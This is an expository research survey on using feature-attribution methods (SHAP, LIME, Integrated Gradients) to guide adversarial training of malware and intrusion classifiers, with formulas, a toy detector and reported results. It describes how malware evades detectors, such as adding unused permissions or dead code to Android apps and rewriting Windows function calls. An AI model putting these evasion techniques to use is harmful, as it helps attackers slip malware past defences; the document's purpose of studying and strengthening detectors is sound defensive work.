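# Explanations in adversarial training for security classifiers: what they add and where they mislead

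## Security classifiers, adversarial training and feature attributions

A security classifier is a model that labels files, apps, web addresses or network flows as benign or malicious. Developers train it on large collections of labeled samples, then use it to score new ones. Attackers respond with evasion attacks, in which they change a malicious sample so that the classifier labels it benign but it still does its harm.

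The standard countermeasure is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model, add the altered samples to the training data with their true labels, and train again. Several research groups have proposed guiding this process with explanation methods, which are algorithms that estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. A developer who knows which features a classifier depends on can guess fairly well what an attacker will change, and can train against that specific change. But the guess is only as good as the explanation, and explanation methods define "contributed" in different ways, sometimes with opposite practical implications for the same app.

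### From files and traffic to feature vectors

A classifier takes numbers as input, so a program must first turn each sample into a fixed-length list of numbers, called its feature vector. Researchers call the set of all such vectors the feature space, and real files and traffic the problem space. The difference matters in security because an attacker has to produce a working program, not just a feature vector.

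Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, describe the process for Drebin, a popular Android malware detector. An Android app is a compressed archive, and Drebin takes strings from two files inside it. The manifest declares the hardware, permissions and components that the app needs and the system events to which it responds. The compiled code supplies calls to sensitive or restricted system functions, the permissions that the code really uses, and network addresses. Each distinct string in the training apps becomes one coordinate of the vector, with the value 1 if an app contains the string and 0 if it does not. An app that asks to send text messages therefore has a 1 at the coordinate for the permission SEND_SMS. The vector has more than a million coordinates, nearly all of them 0 for any one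 app. Drebin scores it with a linear function,

$$f(x) = w^\top x + b,$$

where $w$ holds one learned weight per feature and $b$ is a constant, the bias. A score of 0 or more means malware.

Windows programs need different treatment because much of the useful information about them is numerical. A typical feature extractor parses the executable's header, lists the library functions the program imports, measures the size and randomness of each section, and counts how often each byte value occurs. The resulting vector mixes 0/1 entries with counts and real-valued measurements.

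A network flow is the traffic of one connection between two machines. Its features summarise the packets by protocol, duration, packet lengths and bytes sent in each direction. Intrusion detectors often add statistics over many connections. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a 2022 survey by Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, gives the example of port scanning, in which an attacker probes a machine for open entry points. A scan produces many short connections and few successful logins.

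### What an attacker can change

Melis and colleagues write the evasion of an Android detector as an optimisation problem. The attacker starts from the malware's vector $x$ and looks for a vector $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} f(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x-x'\|_1 \le \varepsilon,\quad x_{\mathrm{lb}} \le x' \le x_{\mathrm{ub}},\quad x' \in \{0,1\}^d .$$

For 0/1 features, the first constraint limits the number of flips to $\varepsilon$. The lower and upper bounds determine which flips are possible. Setting $x_{\mathrm{lb}} = x$ prevents any 1 from becoming a 0, so the attacker can only add features.

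That restriction is less limiting than it seems, because removing a feature means taking out part of the program, often a part the malware needs. An app that steals text messages, for example, needs permission to read them. Adding features is much safer. An extra permission in the manifest doesn't change the app's existing behaviour, and extra code never runs if it is placed after a return instruction or in a method that no other code calls.

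The same asymmetry holds, though less strictly, for the other kinds of sample. An attacker can append bytes to the end of a Windows executable. In network traffic, an attacker can pad packets or slow a connection down, but cannot drop the packets that carry the attack. Traffic features also depend on one another. Padding one packet changes both the byte total and the mean packet length, so the attacker cannot change one feature alone.

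Adding features has limits on Android too. Before extracting the features, a defender can remove code that never runs. The attacker must then alter code that does run, without breaking the app or causing odd side effects. Melis and colleagues warn that injecting many features this way may not always be feasible.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training puts the attacker's optimisation inside the developer's:

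$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The loss $\ell$ is large when the prediction is far from the true label $y$, and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of alterations that the attacker can make to $x$. The inner maximum is the largest loss that any of these alterations causes. The developer then looks for model parameters $\theta$ that keep this loss small on average over the training data.

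Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network, so developers approximate it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a one-step approximation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big).$$

The gradient gives, for each feature, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every feature the full permitted distance $\varepsilon$ in that direction. For logistic regression, a linear model, this is the most damaging change allowed. The score shifts by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which grows with the number of features, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one. A logistic regression separated handwritten 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%. One FGSM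 step with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, on pixel values between 0 and 1, raised the error to 99%.

Goodfellow and colleagues then trained neural networks on a loss that gives equal weight to the clean digits and their altered copies. The error on one-step samples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with errors of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. The benefit therefore comes from the direction of the alteration, which is the basic reason to think that better information about direction could help a defence. But the gradient already supplies a direction with little computation, so explanations may not add much. The argument for them is stronger where the model has no useful gradient, as with the tree ensembles common in malware detection.

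Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with several small ones:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x^{(t)}),y)\big)\Big).$$

After each step of size $\eta$, the projection $\Pi$ moves the sample back to the nearest point that the attacker's budget permits. Recomputing the gradient each time lets the attack follow a curved loss, but each step then requires one more pass through the model. *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) uses seven steps for ordinary adversarial training on small photographs, each a quarter of the total budget. Melis and colleagues' Android version performs gradient descent directly on the score $f$, and its projection also enforces the 0/1 values and the ban on removals.

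Adversarial training is evaluated by clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is accuracy on samples that have not been altered to fool the model. Robust accuracy is accuracy on samples altered by a particular attack at a particular strength, and it means little unless both are stated. The two can move in opposite directions. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks, the error on clean digits fell from 1.14% to about 0.78%, and the error under attack fell too. But every defence that Hahnemann and colleagues tested lowered clean accuracy, by 5 to 22 percentage points. Both results concern images, and malware needs its own measurements because its features are discrete and its changes are one-sided.

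### How attribution methods assign credit

An attribution measures how much one input feature contributed to one prediction. When malware is the positive class, a positive attribution means the feature pushed the prediction towards "malicious", and a negative one means it pushed the prediction towards "benign".

The simplest attribution is the gradient of the score,

$$\mathrm{Gradient}_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

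which measures how fast the score would change if feature $i$ changed slightly. It gives relevance to features that the app does not contain, and Melis and colleagues note that this makes the predictions hard to interpret. Gradient times input avoids the problem by multiplying each entry by the feature's value:

$$\mathrm{GradientTimesInput}_i(x) = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

An absent feature has $x_i = 0$ and so always gets zero.

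Both methods use the gradient at one point only, and it can vanish there even though the feature matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the variable accounts for the whole rise from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline $x'$ that represents a neutral input, and collects the gradients along the straight line between the two:

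$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the full rise in the output. Integrated Gradients attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. For a linear model with an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input give the same attributions.

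SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players. Here the features are the players and the score is the payoff. For $d$ features forming the set $N$,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

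where $v(S)$ is the expected score when only the features in $S$ are known. One can picture an analyst who uncovers an app's features one at a time, in random order, and notes how the expected score changes when feature $i$ comes up. The SHAP value is the average of that change over all orders. Before the analyst uncovers anything, the expected score is the base value $\mathbb{E}[f]$, the average score over a background set of apps. The base value plus all the attributions gives the actual score.

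The exact sum runs over every subset of features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit at about 20 features for a general model, so most uses of SHAP rely on sampling or on shortcuts for particular model types. For a linear model with independent features, the shortcut is exact: $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$. Independence is a strong assumption for malware, because a permission and the system call that needs it tend to occur together. Filling in one without regard to the other produces apps that nobody would write. The alternative is to condition the unknown features on the known ones. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two methods give different SHAP values whenever features depend on each other.

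LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model $g$ to the classifier in the neighbourhood of one input:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

LIME makes many variants $z$ of the input by switching off random subsets of its components, and runs the classifier on each. The vector $z'$ records which components remain. LIME then fits a linear model, giving more weight $\pi_x(z)$ to variants closer to the original. The term $\Omega(g)$ limits the number of features in the explanation, and the fitted coefficients are the attributions. Neither LIME nor the general form of SHAP needs access to the model's internals.

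Three other terms recur in this literature. Grad-CAM produces a heat map for an image classifier by averaging the gradients over each channel of a convolutional layer and weighting each channel's activations by its average. DALEX is a software package that wraps any type of trained model and computes several kinds of explanation for it. A counterfactual is the smallest feasible change to an input that changes the prediction, which is close to the definition of an evasion attack when the model is a malware detector.

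Researchers judge explanations by faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation identifies what the model relies on, and by explanation stability, how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Neither guarantees the other. Hahnemann and colleagues observe that a model producing the same explanation for every input would be perfectly stable but practically useless.

### One detector, two answers

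A small linear detector shows how much the choice of method can matter. It has a bias of −2 and seven features. Three are suspicious (s1 to s3), with weights 2, 1 and 1, and four look harmless (h1 to h4), with weights −3, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.4. A score of 0 or more means malware, as in Drebin. An app with all three suspicious features and none of the harmless ones scores −2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the detector labels it malware.

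The only good option for an attacker who can only add features is to add h1, which lowers the score to −1, so the app passes as benign. Adding h2, h3 and h4 together lowers the score only to 1, which is still malware. A developer would therefore want an explanation to show that h1 is the weak point.

FGSM evades the classifier differently. The absolute weights sum to 8, so a step of size $\varepsilon$ lowers the score by $8\varepsilon$, and any $\varepsilon$ above 0.25 flips the label. Just above that threshold, the resulting vector contains about three quarters of each suspicious feature and one quarter of each harmless one. No app corresponds to this vector, so the attack succeeds in feature space but has no counterpart in problem space.

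For SHAP, suppose that each suspicious feature occurs in a tenth of the background apps and each harmless one in half of them.

| Feature | Weight (the gradient) | Value in the app | Background frequency | Gradient times input | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| s2 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| s3 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| h1 | −3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| h2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 |
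| h3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 |
| h4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Sum | | | | 4 | 5.6 |

Gradient times input assigns h1 an attribution of zero. SHAP assigns it +1.5, the second-largest attribution, because half of the background apps have h1 and its absence here makes this app look more like malware than the average app does. The two methods disagree about the feature that the attacker would add. LIME agrees with gradient times input because its sampling, as Ribeiro and colleagues describe it, only switches off components that the input already has, so it never tests the effect of adding h1.

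Both columns are correct, and they differ only because they use different reference points. The gradient-times-input values sum to 4, the difference between this app's score and the score of −2 for an app with no features. The SHAP values sum to 5.6, the difference between this app's score and the average background score of −2 + 0.4 − 2 = −3.6. (Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models gives the bias $b$ as the base value, which would make the sum 1.6 too high here; their general definition, the expected prediction, gives the correct base value.) Integrated Gradients with the background average as its baseline would reproduce the SHAP column exactly, and SHAP with an empty app as its only background sample would reproduce the gradient-times-input column. A paper that reports "SHAP values" without the background set therefore hasn't fully defined them.

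The plain gradient immediately identifies h1, with a value of −3. But in a linear model the gradient is the same for every app, including those that already contain h1, where adding it would have no effect.

Explanations of real models disagree more than this, because the models' features interact. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction.

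### Where explanations enter a defence

Developers have used explanations at four points in a defence, and the toy detector gives some idea of what to expect at each.

The simplest use of an explanation is to help diagnose a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME then showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", an artefact of the message headers that appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly always in the same class. A malware detector can also learn accidental patterns in its training set, which an attacker can then copy. In *SoK*, a survey of explainable machine learning in computer security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) found that only 22.3% of the studies they reviewed supported model designers, while 58% supported model users. They also count adversaries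 among those who use explanations, since a list of influential features can guide an attacker.

A developer can also use explanations to create training data, either by altering the features with the largest attributions or by generating counterfactuals and labelling them correctly. Training the toy detector on copies of its malware with h1 added would push the weight of −3 towards zero, as the developer wants, but a method that selected features by gradient times input on this app would never make those copies. Image researchers have also tried masking. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one earlier method that hides the low-scoring parts of an image and requires the prediction to stay the same, and another that hides the highest-scoring parts so that the network learns to use more of the evidence.

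A third group of methods adds a penalty to the training loss. In general form the developer minimises

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \lambda\, d\big(\Phi(x), M(x)\big),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the model's attribution, $M(x)$ marks the features on which the model ought to rely, $d$ measures the distance between them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The choice of attribution matters here as well. On the toy app, a penalty on gradient times input puts no pressure on the weight of h1, because the attribution is zero whatever the weight is. A penalty on the SHAP value does.

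Chen and colleagues combine such a penalty with adversarial training. Their method is a form of explanation-guided adversarial training, which uses explanations to make predictions more robust. Explanation-aware adversarial training, despite its similar name, aims to make the model's explanations harder to manipulate. It trains the model on samples from explanation-aware attacks, in which the attacker controls the explanation as well as, or instead of, the prediction. Hahnemann and colleagues generate these samples by running PGD on a weighted sum of a prediction loss and an explanation loss. Chen and colleagues' method is close to explanation-aware training because it also penalises any change in the Grad-CAM map between a clean image and its altered copy. But the attack that produces the copy maximises only the classification loss, so under this terminology the method is explanation-guided,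 with an added stability term.

Finally, developers can leave the classifier as it is and feed its attributions to a second detector, which learns to recognise those of altered samples. When the attacker adds h1 to the toy app, h1's SHAP value changes from +1.5 to −1.5 while s1, s2 and s3 keep their high positive values, and a detector could learn to flag that combination. As before, whether the attributions reveal the alteration depends on the attribution method. Bhusal and colleagues found that the attributions of benign and adversarial samples differed with plain gradients, but found no statistically significant difference with Integrated Gradients.

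## How far adversarial training alone protects security classifiers

An explanation is worth adding to a defence only if the defence then works better than adversarial training alone. Adversarial training alone can stop almost every altered sample or almost none, depending on the features, the model and the attack.

### What decides the outcome on Android

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) introduces Rubik, a framework for studying what determines the outcome of adversarial training. Its ten factors are the distribution and volume of the data, the number, sparsity and type of the features, the flexibility of the classifier, and four training settings. Those settings are how many features the training attack may change, how confidently the model misclassifies the attack's samples, what share of the malware the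 attack alters, and whether the alterations respect the limits of real apps.

Bostani and colleagues trained just over 1,000 models, which took more than six months. Testing every combination would have required about 27,000. They used two collections of Android apps, three types of classifier (a linear model, a decision tree and a deep neural network) and two feature sets. The feature sets were Drebin, cut to its 10,000 most distinctive features, and RAMDA, which has 379.

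Most of the training used PGD or JSMA, two attacks that edit feature vectors directly. JSMA ranks features by a gradient-based saliency score and changes the top ones, so it already chooses features much as an attribution method would. The tests used two attacks that stay within the limits of real apps. PK-Greedy uses full knowledge of the classifier, while EvadeDroid can only query it.

The first of Bostani and colleagues' four main conclusions is that flexible models cope best with adversarial training. On Drebin features, PGD training with a budget of 100 changes lowered the linear model's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) on unaltered apps from 86.1% to 72.6%. With a budget of 50, the deep network's score rose from 88.9% to 89.7%.

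They also found that the share of altered malware controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, and that deep networks can handle a larger share than linear models. Compact feature sets were easier to defend. Of 20 deep networks trained with JSMA at different budgets, 17 closed more than half of their remaining gap to perfect robustness against PK-Greedy with RAMDA features, but only 12 with Drebin features.

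Their last conclusion is that robustness depends on whether the training changes the same features as the attack, rather than on how smooth the decision boundary is. When they raised a decision tree's training budget from 50 to 55, its robust accuracy fell from 58.1% to 18.8%, although the measured roughness of its boundary barely changed. This conclusion matters most for explanations because developers hope to use them to predict what an attacker will change. However, the direct evidence for overlap is thin, consisting of a few plots for deep networks on RAMDA features.

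### Why realisable samples help only under some conditions

An altered app is realisable if an attacker could build it. It must keep its malicious behaviour, survive any preprocessing and look plausible. Earlier work by Dyrmishi and colleagues found that training on realisable apps gives better protection against realistic attacks. Bostani and colleagues found that whether it does so depends on the feature set.

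With Drebin features, training a deep network on PK-Greedy's apps raised its robust accuracy by 63.6 points against PK-Greedy but by only 0.3 against EvadeDroid. Training on JSMA's unrealisable vectors raised it by 59.3 points against PK-Greedy and 48.4 against EvadeDroid. With RAMDA features, by contrast, training on EvadeDroid's apps worked better than training on JSMA's vectors. The apps added 86.0 points against PK-Greedy and 84.8 against EvadeDroid, compared with 51.2 and 65.4 for the vectors.

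The likely reason is that one realistic attack changes only a small part of a space of 10,000 sparse features, so a different attack can use other features. With 379 features the two attacks overlap much more, but training on PK-Greedy's apps still gained only 31.0 points against EvadeDroid. Bostani and colleagues suggest that an attack following gradients keeps returning to the same few weak spots, whereas a blind search explores more widely.

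Training on realisable samples fairly consistently protected performance on clean data. The linear model on Drebin features kept an F1 score of 85.1% after training on PK-Greedy's apps, compared with 72.6% after PGD training. But its robustness to PK-Greedy rose by only 9.7 points, compared with 46.1 after PGD training. Each realisable sample also takes over 200 seconds to make, or about one second with a shortcut that precomputes how every program change affects the features. Even with the shortcut, one pass through the training data can take 15 hours.

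How well adversarial training protects a detector can also depend greatly on which realisable attack is used. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained Android detectors on two attacks that transplant code from benign apps. Training on their own attack, which learns its strategy by reinforcement learning, kept the success of both attacks below 17%. Training on the older attack left the detector more than five times as vulnerable to the newer one. The protection also weakened as attackers gained modifications that the defender had not trained on.

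### Windows malware that keeps changing

Malware also changes over time for reasons unrelated to attacks on the classifier, a process called drift. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) studied AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that adapts to drift. AdvDA turns each program into an image and classifies it with a neural network. During training, the network also learns to represent old and new samples similarly, so that what it learned from the plentiful labels on old samples still applies to new ones. The old samples came from March to May 2024. In each of five monthly windows, Li and colleagues added 500 labeled samples from one month and tested the detector on the next.

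Li and colleagues compared nine versions of the detector: one undefended, six trained on PGD and two trained on MalGuise. PGD slightly shifts the image's pixels, whereas MalGuise rewrites the program itself. It redirects function calls through new code at the end of the file, pads that code with instructions that do nothing, and uses the detector's score to search for the best places to do this. They ran both attacks from scratch on every defended model, using only malware that all nine versions detected before alteration.

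The table shows five of the nine. Attack success is the share of detected malware that evades detection after alteration. Both PGD defences were trained at the weaker of two strengths.

| Training samples altered | Weaker PGD succeeds | Stronger PGD succeeds | MalGuise succeeds | Unaltered malware detected | Hours per window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
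| New, by PGD | 28.6% | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 0.71 |
| Old and new, by PGD | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| New, by MalGuise | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| Old and new, by MalGuise | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Altering the old samples was essential against PGD but counterproductive against MalGuise. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how each attack changes files. PGD makes small changes across the whole image, and they are similar enough between files that resistance learned on old malware carries over to new malware. MalGuise makes local changes that depend on where a particular program calls its functions, so training on a rewritten file from March does little to help the classifier recognize one from September. Altering the old files as well lowered MalGuise's success by 1.9 points but more than halved the detection of unaltered malware.

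The design may exaggerate that loss. The rewritten old files replaced the originals in the training set, and only rewritten files that had evaded the detector were included, which probably left fewer examples to learn from. None of the variants included both the original old malware and the rewritten files.

The drop from 100% to 3.2% holds for the weaker PGD attack. Against a PGD attack four times as strong, the best defence still let 12.1% through, and it detected only 57.5% of unaltered malware. MalGuise's initial success rate was only 13% because small local changes barely affect the image network. The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, a detector that reads raw bytes. The fall from 13% to 5.1% is therefore a modest gain on a detector that already resisted the attack fairly well.

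Adversarial training on MalGuise attacks left the detector fully exposed to PGD attacks, and training on PGD attacks had no consistent effect on its robustness to MalGuise.

### Repeated rounds, and a result on network traffic

How often the developer repeats the training can matter as much as the choice of attack. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, defended a random forest, a type of tree ensemble, against an attack called MAB-malware. The attack tries edits to a Windows program, such as appending benign content or renaming sections, and learns which ones work. In the one-round version, the defenders attacked their model once and retrained it on the results. In the repeated version they continued for three to five rounds, keeping all earlier samples. The attack then ran again on each finished model, with these success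 rates:

| Malware family | No adversarial training | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

One round of adversarial training teaches the model about the edits that fooled its previous version, but the attacker can switch to other edits. For DCRat, the attack produced a full batch of 155 evasive files three times in a row before it suddenly stopped working. A developer who gave up after the second batch would have concluded that adversarial training was useless for DCRat.

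Clean accuracy did not fall for any family. But the experiment is small, with 250 malicious and 250 benign samples per family, and the 1.9% for Strab is consistent with a single file out of 53. MAB-malware also generated both the training and the test attacks, so the zeros show resistance only to that tool.

Results on intrusion detection are weaker. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (Nasir, Javed and colleagues, 2026) reports results on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network flows. Under PGD, an undefended network classified 8.9% of flows correctly. Adversarial training with some extra loss terms raised this to 28.7%. The researchers' own method, which adds penalties on the sensitivity of each hidden layer, reached 33.2%, still worse than guessing between two classes. Clean accuracy stayed between 94% and 95% throughout.

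Two problems also cast doubt on the comparison. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move each feature by at most 0.1 from its random starting point, although the budget was 0.3. It did less damage than the one-step FGSM on both defended networks, which suggests that it was weaker than it could have been. The learned weights on the layer penalties also started at 1 and ended near −19. A penalty with a negative weight rewards the sensitivity it was supposed to reduce, so the extra 4.5 points probably came from something else.

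The attacks also changed only feature vectors and produced no traffic. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) lists as future research both altered traffic that still works as an attack and attackers who adapt by querying the detector.

### Tests for judging a defence

In *Adversarial Training to Improve Accuracy and Robustness*, Lobascio, Andresini and colleagues trained a Windows malware detector on FGSM samples. Its accuracy on unaltered files rose from 91.9% to 93.8%. On a mixture of those files and malware altered by GAMMA, an attack that injects content from benign programs, it rose from 88.2% to 89.6%. These gains don't show how well the detector would resist an attacker who targeted it. Six tests help to determine that for any defence, with or without explanations. Four of them address assumptions that Bostani and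 colleagues consider misleading.

1. The evaluation should report robust accuracy separately, at several attack strengths. Lobascio and colleagues' mixture contains about four unaltered files for every altered one, which hides most of the effect. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, instead measure detection as the attacker changes more and more bytes. Bostani and colleagues add that robust accuracy alone is not enough to compare models with different starting points. If $R_v$ is robust accuracy in percent before adversarial training and $R_h$ is the value after it, they recommend the share of the possible improvement,

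$$R_{\mathrm{rel}} = 100 \cdot \frac{R_h - R_v}{100 - R_v}.$$

   A rise from 20% to 60% and one from 80% to 90% both score 50.

2. The attack should be adaptive, meaning that the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defence. The GAMMA files were made to fool MalConv, so they never probed the new detector's own weaknesses. Full knowledge isn't automatically the worst case, however. EvadeDroid often did more damage than PK-Greedy to deep networks trained on PGD, because it can make different changes to the app. A good evaluation includes both kinds of attacker.

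3. At least one attack should work in problem space and produce real files or traffic. Preserving the malicious behaviour is not sufficient for this. Some Android attacks add entries to the manifest that a defender could strip out before classification, and resisting those proves little.

4. The evaluation should give the cost in clean accuracy at a fixed rate of false alarms. Lobascio and colleagues' precision and recall imply that false alarms on 13,494 benign files rose from about 46 to about 123. Some of the extra detections may therefore come from a detector that is simply quicker to call a file malware.

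5. Plain adversarial training should be among the comparisons, with the same attack budget and as many rounds. An ordinary model with good features belongs there too. In Ponte and colleagues' benchmark of 30 Windows detectors, a tree ensemble without any adversarial training had the highest robustness score, 0.80 out of 1, while MalConv scored 0.18.

6. The researchers should repeat the training with different random seeds and report the spread. Bostani and colleagues warn that repetition does not guarantee a reliable conclusion, and for large studies they recommend fixing the seed instead. A fixed seed makes a run reproducible, but it cannot show whether another seed would have erased a gain of four or five points.

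## Evenly spread attributions as a sign of robustness

An attacker who can make only a few changes will pick the ones that lower the malware score most. A detector that relies on a few features is easy to evade this way, because changing those few is enough. A developer might therefore prefer a detector that relies about equally on many features, and might hope to recognise one from its attributions without attacking it.

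In the small detector from the first section, the four harmless features have weights of −3, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.4, so adding h1 alone lowers the malware's score from 2 to −1 and lets it evade detection. A second detector could instead give each of the four a weight of −1. The weights would still sum to −4, and the malware would still score 2 because it contains none of these features. But the first addition would lower the score only to 1 and the second to 0, which still counts as malware, so evasion would take three additions instead of one.

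The two detectors also treat some unaltered apps differently. A legitimate messaging app that has h1 and all three suspicious features scores −1 on the first detector and 1 on the second, so the second raises a false alarm. If h1 is strong evidence that an app is harmless, evening out the weights discards some of that evidence.

### Sec-SVM puts a limit on every weight

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, built this idea into the training of Drebin. Drebin normally uses a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for weights that separate malware from benign apps by a wide margin. Their version, Sec-SVM, solves the same problem with a lower and an upper bound on each weight:

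$$\min_{w,b}\; \tfrac12 w^\top w + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i f(x_i)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_k^{\mathrm{lb}}\le w_k\le w_k^{\mathrm{ub}},\; k=1,\dots,d .$$

The label $y_i$ is +1 for malware and −1 for a benign app. The first term keeps the weights small, the second penalises training apps that are misclassified or too close to the boundary, and $C$ sets the balance between them.

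The bounds work because of a simple inequality. If an attacker changes $K$ features, the average drop in score per change is at most

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}|w_{(k)}| \;\le\; \max_j |w_j| ,$$

where $w_{(1)}, w_{(2)},\dots$ are the weights in descending order of absolute size. The largest weight therefore caps the effect of any single change, and a lower cap means that the attacker needs more changes.

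Demontis, Melis and colleagues tested this on 10,000 Drebin features against an attacker who knew the weights. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes to the malware, while Sec-SVM's fell that far only after fifteen. The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM detected slightly less of the unaltered malware than the ordinary SVM did.

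### Measuring evenness from attributions

A nonlinear detector has no single list of weights to inspect, so Melis and colleagues asked whether the evenness of its attributions could indicate robustness instead. Computing attributions with gradient times input is faster than attacking the detector, because it needs one gradient per app, whereas an attack can take thousands of steps.

They used two collections of Android apps. Drebin has 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps from 2010 to 2012, and Tesseract has 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016. In each of five runs, they trained on 60,000 randomly chosen apps and tested on the rest. They compared four linear classifiers (an ordinary SVM, Sec-SVM, logistic regression and ridge regression) and an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which scores an app by its similarity to training apps.

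They explained each prediction with the plain gradient, gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients with an empty app as the baseline, and then computed two evenness metrics. Let $r_{(1)},\dots,r_{(m)}$ be the attributions in descending order of absolute size, and let $F(r,k)$ be the share of the total absolute attribution that the top $k$ features hold. Then

$$\mathcal{E}_1(r)=\frac{2}{m-1}\Big[m-\sum_{k=1}^{m}F(r,k)\Big],\qquad
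\mathcal{E}_2(r)=\frac{1}{m}\,\frac{\sum_i |r_i|}{\max_i |r_i|}.$$

$\mathcal{E}_1$ is 0 when one feature has all the attribution and 1 when every feature has the same amount. $\mathcal{E}_2$ is the average absolute attribution divided by the largest, and it also reaches 1 when all are equal. For the plain gradient of the two toy detectors, evening out the weights raises $\mathcal{E}_1$ from 0.50 to 0.88 and $\mathcal{E}_2$ from 0.38 to 0.57.

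Both metrics depend on $m$, the number of attributions included, because attributions of zero count as unevenness. Melis and colleagues give $m$ as 1,000. But the percentages in their two worked examples fit only if $m$ is about 43 and 205, so they probably left out features that the app doesn't contain.

They summarised robustness in an Adversarial Robustness Metric. For a budget of $\varepsilon$ added features, they attacked each app and recorded the classifier's loss $\ell_i$ on the altered version. The metric is the average of

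$$R(\mathcal{D}_\varepsilon,f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-\ell_i}$$

over several budgets, where $\mathcal{D}_\varepsilon$ is the set of $n$ altered apps. An app contributes 1 if the classifier still labels it correctly with no loss, and close to 0 if the classifier is badly wrong.

### Which methods tracked robustness

The table gives the rank correlation between $\mathcal{E}_1$, computed from Integrated Gradients, and the robustness metric. Each correlation is taken across apps within a single classifier. A value of 1 would mean that apps with more even attributions were always harder to disguise.

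| Classifier | Drebin | Tesseract |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Linear SVM | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SVM with RBF kernel | 0.94 | 0.79 |

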